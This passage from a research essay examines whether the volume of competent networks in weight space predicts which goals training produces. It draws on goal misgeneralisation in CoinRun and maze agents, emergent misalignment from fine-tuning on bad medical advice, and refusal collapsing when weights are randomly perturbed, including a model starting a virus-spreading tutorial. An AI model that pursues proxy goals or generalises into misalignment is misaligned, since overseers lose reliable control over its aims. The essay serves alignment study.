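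On this account, a random change produces an expert when it happens to push the model into the region where the relevant ability is switched on. Wide regions should then be easier to hit than narrow ones. To measure a region's width, Gröger and colleagues took a trained shift, made it larger or smaller, and rotated it away from its trained direction. The size of the region was the share of these altered shifts that kept at least half of the original gain. They did this for nine behaviours in each of the 18 models:

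- four traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points
- three transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it when a condition holds
- two arbitrary rules: replacing the input's first letter according to a fixed cipher, or answering with the word that a fixed table assigns to that letter

They then searched for each behaviour by randomly changing the weights. For each noise level they drew 300 altered models, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 examples, and tested those on 64 new ones. An altered model counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 0.10 higher than the original on a scale from zero to one.

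The search found an expert for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It found none in the quarter of combinations with the narrowest regions, and the share with an expert rose to 3%, 10% and 17% in the successively wider quarters. The correlation between a region's width and the share of experts was 0.27 across all 18 models and 0.43 across the eight models (72 combinations) in which the search found any expert. Both figures support the idea that width matters, but they leave much of the variation unexplained, and the higher one excludes the ten models in which the search found no experts.

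All 12 successes involved copying, conditional echoing or bullet points. French, the pirate and the grumpy critic had the narrowest regions, and the search produced none of them in any model. The scoring may have contributed, because for those three traits it measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. An answer in the right persona but different words therefore scored poorly. Even the trained shift gained only 0.19 for the grumpy critic, and a random change had to gain more than half of that to count as a success.

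The search did better on GSM8K, where it found experts in 12 of the 18 models. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 87% of the selected copies were still experts on new problems. Gan and Isola traced 19.0 points to format for this same model and task, so many of these experts may simply write their answers in the expected form.

Gröger and colleagues also compared the GSM8K experts with shifts trained on the same task. A constant shift trained to imitate an expert's answers kept 48% of the expert's improvement, compared with 92% when it was trained to imitate a model that already used a trained shift. The experts and the trained shift moved the hidden states in directions with a median cosine of 0.23, where one means the same direction and zero means unrelated. A shared shift thus seems to account for part of what random changes do, perhaps about half.

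None of the nine behaviours is a learned goal. To teach a trait, Gröger and colleagues told the original model to answer in that style, recorded the answers, and trained the shift to reproduce them without the instruction. A model that talks like a pirate may still have the same goals as before. Finding out whether its goals changed would take a test like moving the coin in CoinRun. Copying text and using bullet points are even further from being goals. The result shows that random changes can produce some behaviours much more easily than others. The same could be true of goals, but these experiments didn't measure that.

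### What the draws inherit from pretraining

Gan and Isola also varied the pretraining of a small network to see how this affected networks with nearby weights. The small network predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They pretrained it in three ways, made 1,000 copies of each version with random weight changes of scale 0.002, and tested how each copy continued a straight line.

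Without pretraining, the random changes had almost no effect on the predicted curve, and larger changes altered it visibly but still gave no good continuations. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime. In their thicket regime, where the network was pretrained on a mixture of waves, lines and other curves, the altered networks produced many different continuations, and some followed the line closely. In their plateau regime, where it was pretrained on straight lines alone, the original network already continued the line almost perfectly and random changes could not improve it.

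RandOpt scored near zero on Countdown when it started from untrained language models of any size tested. It also failed to improve GPT-2, a pretrained model with only about 0.1 billion weights. So a high density of solutions around a pretrained model doesn't show that competent language models are common in parameter space as a whole.

In the toy experiment, the training data also determined what kinds of curve the randomly altered networks drew. They drew waves and lines because the original network had learned them. Gröger and colleagues found something similar at successive points in an OLMo model's pretraining. A constant shift could make the model write in 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts after 9 billion tokens of text, and in 38 to 41 after 105 billion. They also tried to teach four models six rules for classifying lists of invented words. With a constant shift, a model learned a rule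 only if a simple test could already recover the right answer from the unaltered model's hidden states.

Something similar probably holds for goals. Imagine a CoinRun network that has learned to run right and ignore the coin. If small random changes to its weights leave it able to finish the training levels, most of the altered networks will presumably run right too. If the original network had instead learned to reach the coin, most of the altered networks would presumably go for the coin. The density of competent policies could be equally high around both networks, but counts of their goals would give opposite results, and each count would mainly reflect what the original network had already learned.

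Centring μ on pretrained weights changes both the numerator and the denominator of μ(G)/μ(C), and those weights are themselves the product of a training run. Gan and Isola suggest thinking of pretrained weights as specifying a distribution over models. This reasonably describes the draws, but any distribution over goals is then largely inherited from pretraining, so it can't serve as a neutral starting point for judging how likely pretraining was to produce a given goal. It could still bear on later training if reinforcement learning picked among nearby models roughly as random sampling does, but that similarity needs its own evidence.

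Counting goals directly is more practical here than it was for the two-joint robot arm, because a few hundred random changes to a large pretrained model's weights can produce enough capable policies to test. To learn more than what one pretrained model already tends to do, researchers would have to repeat the count with models from several independent pretraining runs.

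## Why the volume of competence does not fix the volume of each goal

Success rates like the 3% on CartPole estimate μ(C), the competence volume. Going from there to goals takes a conditional probability. Let G now be the set of all weight settings whose networks pursue a given goal, including networks too clumsy to achieve it. The goal's share of the competent volume is then

P(G | C) = μ(G ∩ C) / μ(C),

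where G ∩ C contains the settings that belong to both sets, so μ(G ∩ C) is the goal volume. To compare two goals, with sets G₁ and G₂, one divides one of these probabilities by the other:

P(G₁ | C) / P(G₂ | C) = μ(G₁ ∩ C) / μ(G₂ ∩ C).

The competence volume μ(C) cancels in the odds between two goals, so the odds depend only on the two goals' own volumes. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and is not an experimental finding about neural networks.

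Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone draws 10,000 random networks for CoinRun and 300 of them reliably finish the training levels. Of those 300, 240 might pursue the coin and 60 just go right, or the reverse. The measured competence volume is 3% in both cases. Drawing ten million networks would make that figure more precise but would not reveal the split between goals. A higher success rate wouldn't help either, because 3,000 competent networks could split 2,400 to 600 in either direction. Only a test such as moving the coin would show which goal is more common.

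### How far selection can shift the goals

The competence volume does limit how much selecting for competence can raise a goal's frequency. G ∩ C can't be larger than G, so

P(G | C) ≤ μ(G) / μ(C).

Dividing both sides by μ(G) shows that a goal can be at most 1/μ(C) times as common among competent networks as among all random networks. When the competence volume is 3%, the limit is a factor of about 33, or about 5 bits, counting each doubling as one bit. When the competence volume is one in a billion, the limit is a factor of a billion, or about 30 bits.

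If one random network in a million pursues a certain goal and 3% of random networks are competent, at most one competent network in 30,000 pursues that goal. If instead only one random network in a billion is competent, every competent network might pursue it.

The same inequality appears in a design for cautious AI agents. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", a proposed safer alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from some ordinary distribution of actions, such as what people do, and picks at random from the top fraction q. It therefore takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the ordinary distribution would. If a disastrous action has a one in a million chance under the ordinary distribution, picking from the top 3% can raise that chance to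 at most one in 30,000. Drawing random networks and keeping the competent ones works the same way, with weight settings in place of actions.

Bayes' rule gives the exact factor by which selecting for competence multiplies a goal's share of networks. It is P(C | G) / μ(C), the fraction of networks with the goal that are competent divided by the fraction of random networks that are. Suppose that, in the world where 240 competent networks pursue the coin, 1,000 of all 10,000 networks do. Then 24% of the coin-seekers are competent, which is eight times the overall rate, so selection raises their share from 10% to 80%. The factor would reach its limit of 33 only if every network with the goal were competent.

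When competent policies are abundant, the goals that training produces therefore depend more on the sampling distribution and less on selection. The random changes to pretrained models are an extreme case. When about 60% of the altered copies do at least as well as the original, keeping only those copies can make a goal at most 1.7 times as common, which is less than one bit of selection, so a goal that is rare among all the altered copies stays rare among the successful ones. How worrying this is depends on how common dangerous goals are in the sampling distribution.

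The bound limits how much selecting for competence can increase the share of networks with a rare goal, but when the competence has a volume of 3%, common goals have almost no protection against losing share. Selection could eliminate a goal that 90% of random networks pursue, since all of the competent networks might belong to the other 10%.

The bound also doesn't give μ(G) itself. With a competence volume of 3%, the bound is at least one whenever μ(G) is 3% or more, so it rules nothing out. Measuring μ(G) would mean assigning goals to the 97% of networks that fail, and it isn't obvious what goal to assign to a CoinRun network that jumps on the spot until time runs out. On tasks where 10,000 random draws all fail, the competence volume is probably below three in 10,000. The limit on amplification is then probably above 3,300, but the draws don't give an upper estimate of it. The bound also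 applies only to random draws that pass a threshold. A training method that selects some competent networks more often than others could shift the goals further.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

Even a complete record of what the 300 networks do would not by itself be enough to sort them by goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward it is maximising. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many different rewards typically make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. That gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on this rule as well as on the observed behaviour.

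How much the ambiguity matters depends on where the rewards differ. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. Some of these changes are harmless, such as giving every position in a game a number Φ and adding γΦ(next position) − Φ(current position) to the reward for each move, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each move of delay. Later moves cancel any bonus for reaching a position with a higher Φ, so the same policies remain optimal in every environment, and the original and changed rewards can count as one goal.

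The ambiguity is more serious for situations that the agent never enters. Observing only where an optimal agent goes leaves its reward elsewhere almost free to vary, as long as going elsewhere doesn't become worthwhile. For example, a network that has played only CoinRun's training levels has never encountered a coin in the middle of a level.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost useless in another where actions have different effects. If a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability, rewards of 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 for the two rooms all make the button worth 5 on average, so they justify the same choices. In a new environment where the button always leads to room A, those rewards make it worth 5, 10 or 0 respectively. The result assumes that the reward can depend on where an action leads. Observing behaviour in several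 environments can remove some of the ambiguity, which is why moving the coin is informative.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can be made to fit any policy, because one can define a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. For example, a CoinRun network that runs past the coin might be competently seeking the wall, or it might be trying to get the coin and failing.

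One might hope to rule out the strange pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this fails, and gave three strange pairs that are nearly as simple as the policy itself:

- a reward of zero, with a planner that always outputs the observed policy
- a reward of one for doing whatever the policy does and zero for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward
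- the negative of that reward, with a planner that always takes the smallest immediate reward

If a sensible pair of planner p and reward R explains the behaviour, one can flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back. The new pair explains the same behaviour and is about as simple, but has the opposite goal. The argument is only partly formal, because simplicity depends on the language used for the description. It still shows that inferring the goal requires an assumption about how competent the agent is. More observation can't supply that assumption, because the argument already takes the whole policy as known.

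This matters less for the learned goal as defined by behaviour than for a claim about what an agent really wants. A pair and its flipped version predict the same actions in every situation, so a count of what networks do is the same whichever of the two we assign to a network. The choice does matter when someone uses the goal to predict what a more capable version of the network would do. A network that seeks the wall skilfully would keep running past the coin as its planning improved, while one that seeks the coin but plans very badly would start to collect it.

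Beliefs cause a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, considered an AI system that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. They described two models of the world that the system might have. Both predict the same results for patients like those seen so far, with good outcomes for 60% on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. The models differ over what would happen if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at a set level. In the first, treatment 1 would then work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would therefore switch to treatment 0 under the second model but not the first, although its goal is the same in both.

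So a test that changes the environment can separate networks with different beliefs as well as networks with different goals. Past behaviour can still rule out a choice in the new environment, and Bellot and colleagues derived a condition for when it does. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. In the blood pressure example, it fails for both treatments. CoinRun's training levels never place the coin away from the wall, so the condition looks similarly hard to meet for that change.

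### Competent policies without a stable goal

Dividing the competent volume among goals assumes that each competent network has one. But a small controller can succeed without a goal if its actions happen to suit the task, and this is more plausible when many policies succeed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that compares two predictions of an agent's behaviour, one based on the assumption that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill and one based on the assumption that it acts at random. The score is higher when the goal-based prediction is more accurate relative to the random one. A mouse that has to go left or right to reach cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always goes towards the cheese. It scores 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it moves at random.

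MacDermott and colleagues then calculated optimal policies' scores for pursuing a goal square in a small grid. The scores fell when the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging it to two, three and four squares. They explain that when more policies do well on a reward, doing well on it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

When competence is abundant, a competent network is weaker evidence of a goal of any kind, intended or not. As a simplified case, suppose that a network pursuing the training goal always succeeds, while a network with no goal succeeds with probability p. By Bayes' rule, observing a success multiplies the odds that the network has the goal by 1/p. If p is 3%, the odds rise by a factor of 33, and if p is one in a billion, they rise by a factor of a billion. These factors match the limits on amplification, because both calculations measure how much information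 passing the test provides.

Another proposal is to ask how a policy is likely to have come about. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compared two ways of producing policies for small artificial environments. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it. If both methods are equally likely to produce it, its behaviour gives no evidence of a goal.

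In environments with ten states and four actions, Xu and Rivera trained simple classifiers to predict which method had produced a policy. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state, which policies rated as goal-directed tended to avoid. So policies produced by listing goals and pursuing each one well are not a typical sample of policies. Drawing random weights is yet another method, and because it favours simple functions, we should not expect its goals to match those from a random list of rewards.

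More capable systems can also lack a stable goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In other grids with two equally short routes, one past a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

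This policy is hard to classify by goal. It clearly pursues the square, but in some runs it also tends to collect keys. The key might be a second goal, or it might distract the model because keys usually matter in games. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises a utility function and generalises perfectly to new environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

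Failures can be inconsistent too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides the errors of leading models into a consistent part and a part that varies when the same model repeats the same task. On every task measured, the varying share was larger when the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment. Varied errors make it hard to attribute the failures to any particular wrong goal. They don't prove that there is no goal, because an agent can have a steady goal and still fail at it in unpredictable ways.

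A count of the 300 networks therefore needs a category for those without a stable goal. If 180 consistently pursued the coin, 45 consistently went right and 75 did different things on different levels, the odds between the two goals would still be four to one, but the coin's share of the competent volume would be 60% instead of 80%. An argument that assumes every competent network has a goal would leave out the other 75.

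### How finely to divide goals

The number of goals in the sample also depends on which differences between goals count. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of wanting to win a tennis match versus wanting to win it by a certain margin. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and one can test each possibility by changing a different thing in the maze. If a list of conditions describes a goal, adding another condition gives a different, narrower goal, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding them.

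Suppose the 240 coin-seeking networks all go for the coin when it moves. The experimenters then add a blue coin and a yellow gem, and find that 80 of the networks go for any coin, 80 for anything yellow, and 80 only for yellow coins. Although none of the networks has changed, the share with the intended goal could now be 80%, 53% or 27%, depending on whether the designers wanted any coin, wanted only yellow ones, or didn't care.

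Splitting a goal into several increases the number of goals but not their total volume. For example, the 240 networks have the same total volume when divided into three groups of 80, although someone still has to decide which groups to call intended.

The grid experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same ambiguity in a measurement. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. As the goal region grew, the policy's score for pursuing the whole region fell, but its score for a narrower goal that rewarded only the nearest squares stayed high. They also note that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. A measure of goals therefore has to restrict which goals it considers, and the result depends on that restriction.

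Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. They also argue that in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good, wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which set a system has. These are good reasons not to treat "the goal" of a network as a hidden label to be discovered. But we can measure volumes without such a label if we specify the tests in advance. For example, the volume of competent networks that ignore a coin placed halfway along a level is well defined, whether or not we call that behaviour a goal.

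### Goals that never appear in the sample

Suppose the experimenters test all 300 competent networks and none of them pursues some third goal, such as avoiding enemies at any cost. If that goal's share of the competent volume is p, the probability that 300 independent competent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So with 95% confidence, the goal has at most about 1% of the competent volume, but the data don't rule out a share of nearly that size.

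This is the "rule of three" from medical statistics, which sets the limit at three divided by the number of cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same caution applies to networks, since a test that never distinguishes between two goals will find no cases of one of them, no matter how many networks it covers.

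The limit applies to groups of goals as well as single ones. If the experimenters choose a thousand unusual goals in advance and no network pursues any of them, the thousand goals together have at most about 1% of the competent volume. For a goal with severe consequences, though, 1% may be far too much. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million competent networks, none of which pursues the goal. If 3% of random networks are competent, finding that many would take 100 million draws. If only one in a billion is competent, finding even 300 would take about 300 billion draws.

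### How the split can change on harder tasks

Competent networks are easiest to collect on easy tasks, but the split between goals measured there may not hold on harder tasks, because competent networks with different goals may become rarer at different rates. Suppose that in the world where 240 networks pursue the coin and 60 go right, each new kind of obstacle eliminates half of the coin-seekers but only 40% of those that go right. After ten new kinds of obstacle, the coin-seeking volume has fallen by a factor of about 1,000 and the right-going volume by a factor of about 165. About 61% of the remaining competent volume now belongs to networks that go right. This change in the majority cannot be inferred from the overall competent volume, which has fallen from 3% to about six in 100,000.

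A known scaling law describes how something similar happens when the task stays the same and the standard gets stricter. Take a trained network at a local minimum of the loss, meaning that small changes to its weights can't reduce its error. As Scherlis and Belrose explain, the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ~ ε^λ

when ε becomes small. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the name for the exponent λ. Its value depends on the minimum. If the loss rises like a bowl in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, but neural networks usually have many directions in which the loss hardly rises, or rises more slowly than in a bowl, and these make λ smaller. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) puts the rule simply: multiplying the tolerated error by c multiplies the volume by c^λ.

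If two regions of competent settings correspond to different goals and have exponents λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio of their volumes changes with the tolerance ε as ε^(λ₁ − λ₂). Suppose coin-seeking has an exponent of 3, going right has an exponent of 2, and coin-seeking has four times the volume at some tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times stricter divides the coin-seeking volume by 1,000 and the going-right volume by 100, so going right then has two and a half times the volume of coin-seeking. Large networks can have much larger exponents, so the ratio could change much faster. If the exponents differ by ten, halving the tolerance changes the ratio by a factor of about 1,000.

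More training data can have a related effect. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution reweights the sampling distribution by how well each setting fits the data. *From Global to Local* (2025) explains that, as data increases, where the posterior concentrates depends mainly on the exponent λ. Among regions that fit the data equally well, those with smaller exponents eventually dominate, even if they started with less volume. If a proxy goal has a smaller exponent than the intended goal, its share of the posterior would grow with more data of the same kind, as long as the data never separated the two goals. Data that did separate them would change the loss and count directly against the proxy.

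The scaling law holds in the limit of small ε, near one minimum, and for a smooth loss. But a score such as the number of levels finished jumps from one value to the next, and a goal may correspond to many separate regions with different exponents. Predicting which goal gains as a task gets harder would therefore require measuring the regions themselves at the level of performance in question.

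## Goals found among equally competent policies

Goal volumes are hard to measure directly, but several groups have trained networks to about the same score and then tested which goal each one pursues. These groups mostly report the share of trained policies that pursue each goal, which depends on the training method as well as the goal volumes.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues measured two kinds of failure. They counted how often the agent died or got stuck when the coin was where it had been in training, which is a failure of ability. They also placed the coin at random in reachable spots and counted how often the agent missed it and ran on to the end. They call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has kept its ability to cross the level.

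An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it on many levels, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similar comparison in which a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can therefore collect more than half of the coins without seeking them.

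Moving the coin distinguishes "reach the coin" from "go right", but not "go right" from "head for the wall". To distinguish the latter two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was going right. Their training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the agent passed the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. One training run had produced two proxies, one in the agent's choice of moves and another in the critic's predictions of reward.

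When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

If a policy that ignores the coin still gets about 55% of randomly placed coins, it loses only about 0.9% of the available reward when the coin is placed randomly in 2% of the levels. A competence volume measured at a pass mark of 95% would therefore include both coin-seekers and right-goers, even though the small difference in their reward affected the outcome of training.

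Changing the training data doesn't always change the learned goal so readily. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in larger regions around the corner. Until the region was quite large, the agents still relied on the corner, even though it was no longer a perfect guide to where the cheese was.

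In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though it needed only half the keys.

### Colour and shape across many training runs

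Langosco and colleagues found that behaviour in each of their games was consistent across random seeds. One was the maze with a yellow line as its goal. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks its picture before passing it to the network, which made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from agents that could not see the line.

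They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and used small mazes without dead ends. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which let them train over 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 levels per choice, recording which object it reached first and how long it took. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement, so any loss of ability was easy to spot. They treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference, because even a competent agent stepped on an unwanted object by accident about 20% of the time.

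| Goal in training | Agents | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, textured background | 100 | Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| Yellow line, textured background | The same 100 | Yellow gem or green line | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line, black background | 100 | Red line or green line | Roughly even split; many had no strong preference |
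| Red line, black background | 100 | Red gem or yellow line | Roughly even split |
| White line, black background | 512 | White gem or yellow line | One capable agent strongly preferred the gem |

The first two rows describe the same agents. When tested against a green line, many of them choose the familiar shape over the familiar colour. Someone who tested them only against a red line would miss this and conclude that nearly all of them had learned to seek yellow things.

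Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how the network receives colours, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line stands out in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it using either one. If the agent relies on the green grid, a green line and a yellow gem both stand out, and the line also has the right shape. Only the gem stands out in the red grid.

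They tested this explanation on the agents trained with black backgrounds. If it is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, since both choices are for the object that stands out in the green grid. The first preference did predict the second, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents. The agents therefore differed in more than whether they preferred colour or shape, which was the intended question. The even split in the fourth row remains unexplained, because a red line stands out in only one grid, so the agents should have had no choice of grid.

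The runs within each group differed only in their random seed, so a fixed training procedure produces a distribution of goals, some of which can be rare. Only one of the 512 agents trained on the white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about one in 20,000 to about one in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this agent by searching 11 different tests for anything unusual, and such a search is much more likely to find some oddity than any particular one.

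The seed sets both the starting weights and the maze levels, so these runs can't show how much each contributes. Varying one while holding the other fixed would separate their effects.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Researchers have compared two solutions to the same language model training task in some detail. The task comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated areas too. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

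The training examples don't require the general misbehaviour, so the researchers tried to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects failed because the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and with a smaller share of bad examples it learned neither behaviour well. The researchers succeeded by penalising changes in the model's answers outside medicine, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

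They made three pairs of narrow and general solutions. One pair used a steering vector, a single list of numbers added to the hidden states of one layer, and the other two used LoRA adapters of different sizes. A steering vector can be narrow even though the model adds it to every input. Gröger and colleagues explain why for their own constant shifts: the later layers process the shift together with the input, so the same shift can affect different inputs differently.

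To compare efficiency, Soligo and colleagues multiplied each solution by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solutions usually reached their lowest loss at a smaller size than the narrow ones, and that loss was lower. To compare stability, they replaced each solution x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. When ε is 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three pairs. They also took narrow solutions, removed the penalty and continued training, and the models became generally misaligned.

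Both comparisons are relevant to volume. Under a bell curve centred on the original chat model, small changes are more probable than large ones, which favours the general solution. A solution that tolerates more noise also probably occupies a wider region. However, the noise test measured the loss around a few trained solutions, not the probability of drawing either kind. The two comparisons may also overlap. If y has the same length as x, larger solutions receive more noise in absolute terms, so the narrow solutions' size also puts them at a disadvantage in the noise test.

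The general solutions were more competent at the training task than the narrow ones. Their rates of bad medical advice look similar, at up to 65% for the narrow model and about 60% for the general one. But one of the researchers, replying to a comment on the post, says the general solutions had a lower training loss and gave more bad advice on medical questions held back from training. A reader suggests in another comment why the losses differ. A narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and it can't do this with certainty for a question about jaw pain, for example. It should then give the bad answer a slightly lower probability, which raises the loss. A generally misaligned model doesn't need to make this distinction. If this is correct, training favors the general solution partly because it fits the training data better. A strict limit on the loss would then exclude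 the narrow solution, and we could learn little from its absence after ordinary training about which of several equally good solutions training favors.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a search for training runs that avoid this trade-off. The researchers trained one model on one dataset with 29 schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. None of the schedules gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

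The general solution may also be less general than its name suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's hidden states. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the farther the prompt was from that data, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they kept the content of the data but rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

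Earlier researchers had extracted a "misalignment direction" from the hidden states of fine-tuned models and found that it was much the same whichever dataset caused the misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for similar kinds of data. In an OLMo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, which makes them practically unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice even increased its rate of misaligned answers.

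*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes another effect of superficial features. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

This does not overturn the comparison between the narrow and general solutions, both of which came from medical advice. But it suggests that "generally misaligned" covers several different dispositions, so a volume estimate for one would not apply to all of them.

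### Refusal under random weight changes

Random changes to the weights can also show whether two trained behaviours survive together. Peng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They drew a random direction in parameter space and scaled it for each layer, so that a step of size α changed the layer by α times the size of its weights. At each of 20 steps between −0.5 and 0.5, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

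In all four open models they tested, refusal stayed close to its original level for small changes and then collapsed abruptly. They call the region where it holds a "safety basin". One model's ability, that of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights, changed more gradually. Its scores on multiple-choice questions in algebra, history and foreign policy each followed a different curve along the same direction. The foreign policy score was slightly higher at α = 0.15 than in the unaltered model.

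Sample answers from the same model show that either of the two behaviours can occur without the other. One prompt asked how much a company had invested if it spent $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. Another asked for a tutorial on making and spreading viruses. At α = −0.25, the model correctly answered $12,000 and began to write the tutorial. At α = 0.25, it refused to write the tutorial but called the investment question unclear. At −0.5 and 0.5, it produced nonsense.

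The test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe, even nonsense, which complicates the measurement. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and found a similar basin. They also checked LLaMA-2's fluency on 80 ordinary prompts. Fluency stayed high until α went beyond about 0.4 in either direction, so some altered models between the edge of the basin and that point wrote fluently but no longer refused.

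Models with similar refusal rates can differ quite a bit in how safe they remain when their weights are altered. On a larger set of 520 harmful requests, the unaltered LLaMA-2 failed to refuse 0.19% and Vicuna, another open model, failed to refuse 2.5%. Peng and colleagues then altered each model's weights in random directions and averaged the safety of the resulting versions, on a scale where 100 means that every version refuses every request. LLaMA-2 scored 85 and Vicuna scored 77.

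They call this average a "volumetric" index, but it doesn't measure volume as defined earlier. It gives equal weight to every distance along a line, whereas nearly all random draws around a large model land at about the same distance from it. Measuring the volume instead could reverse the ranking of two models.

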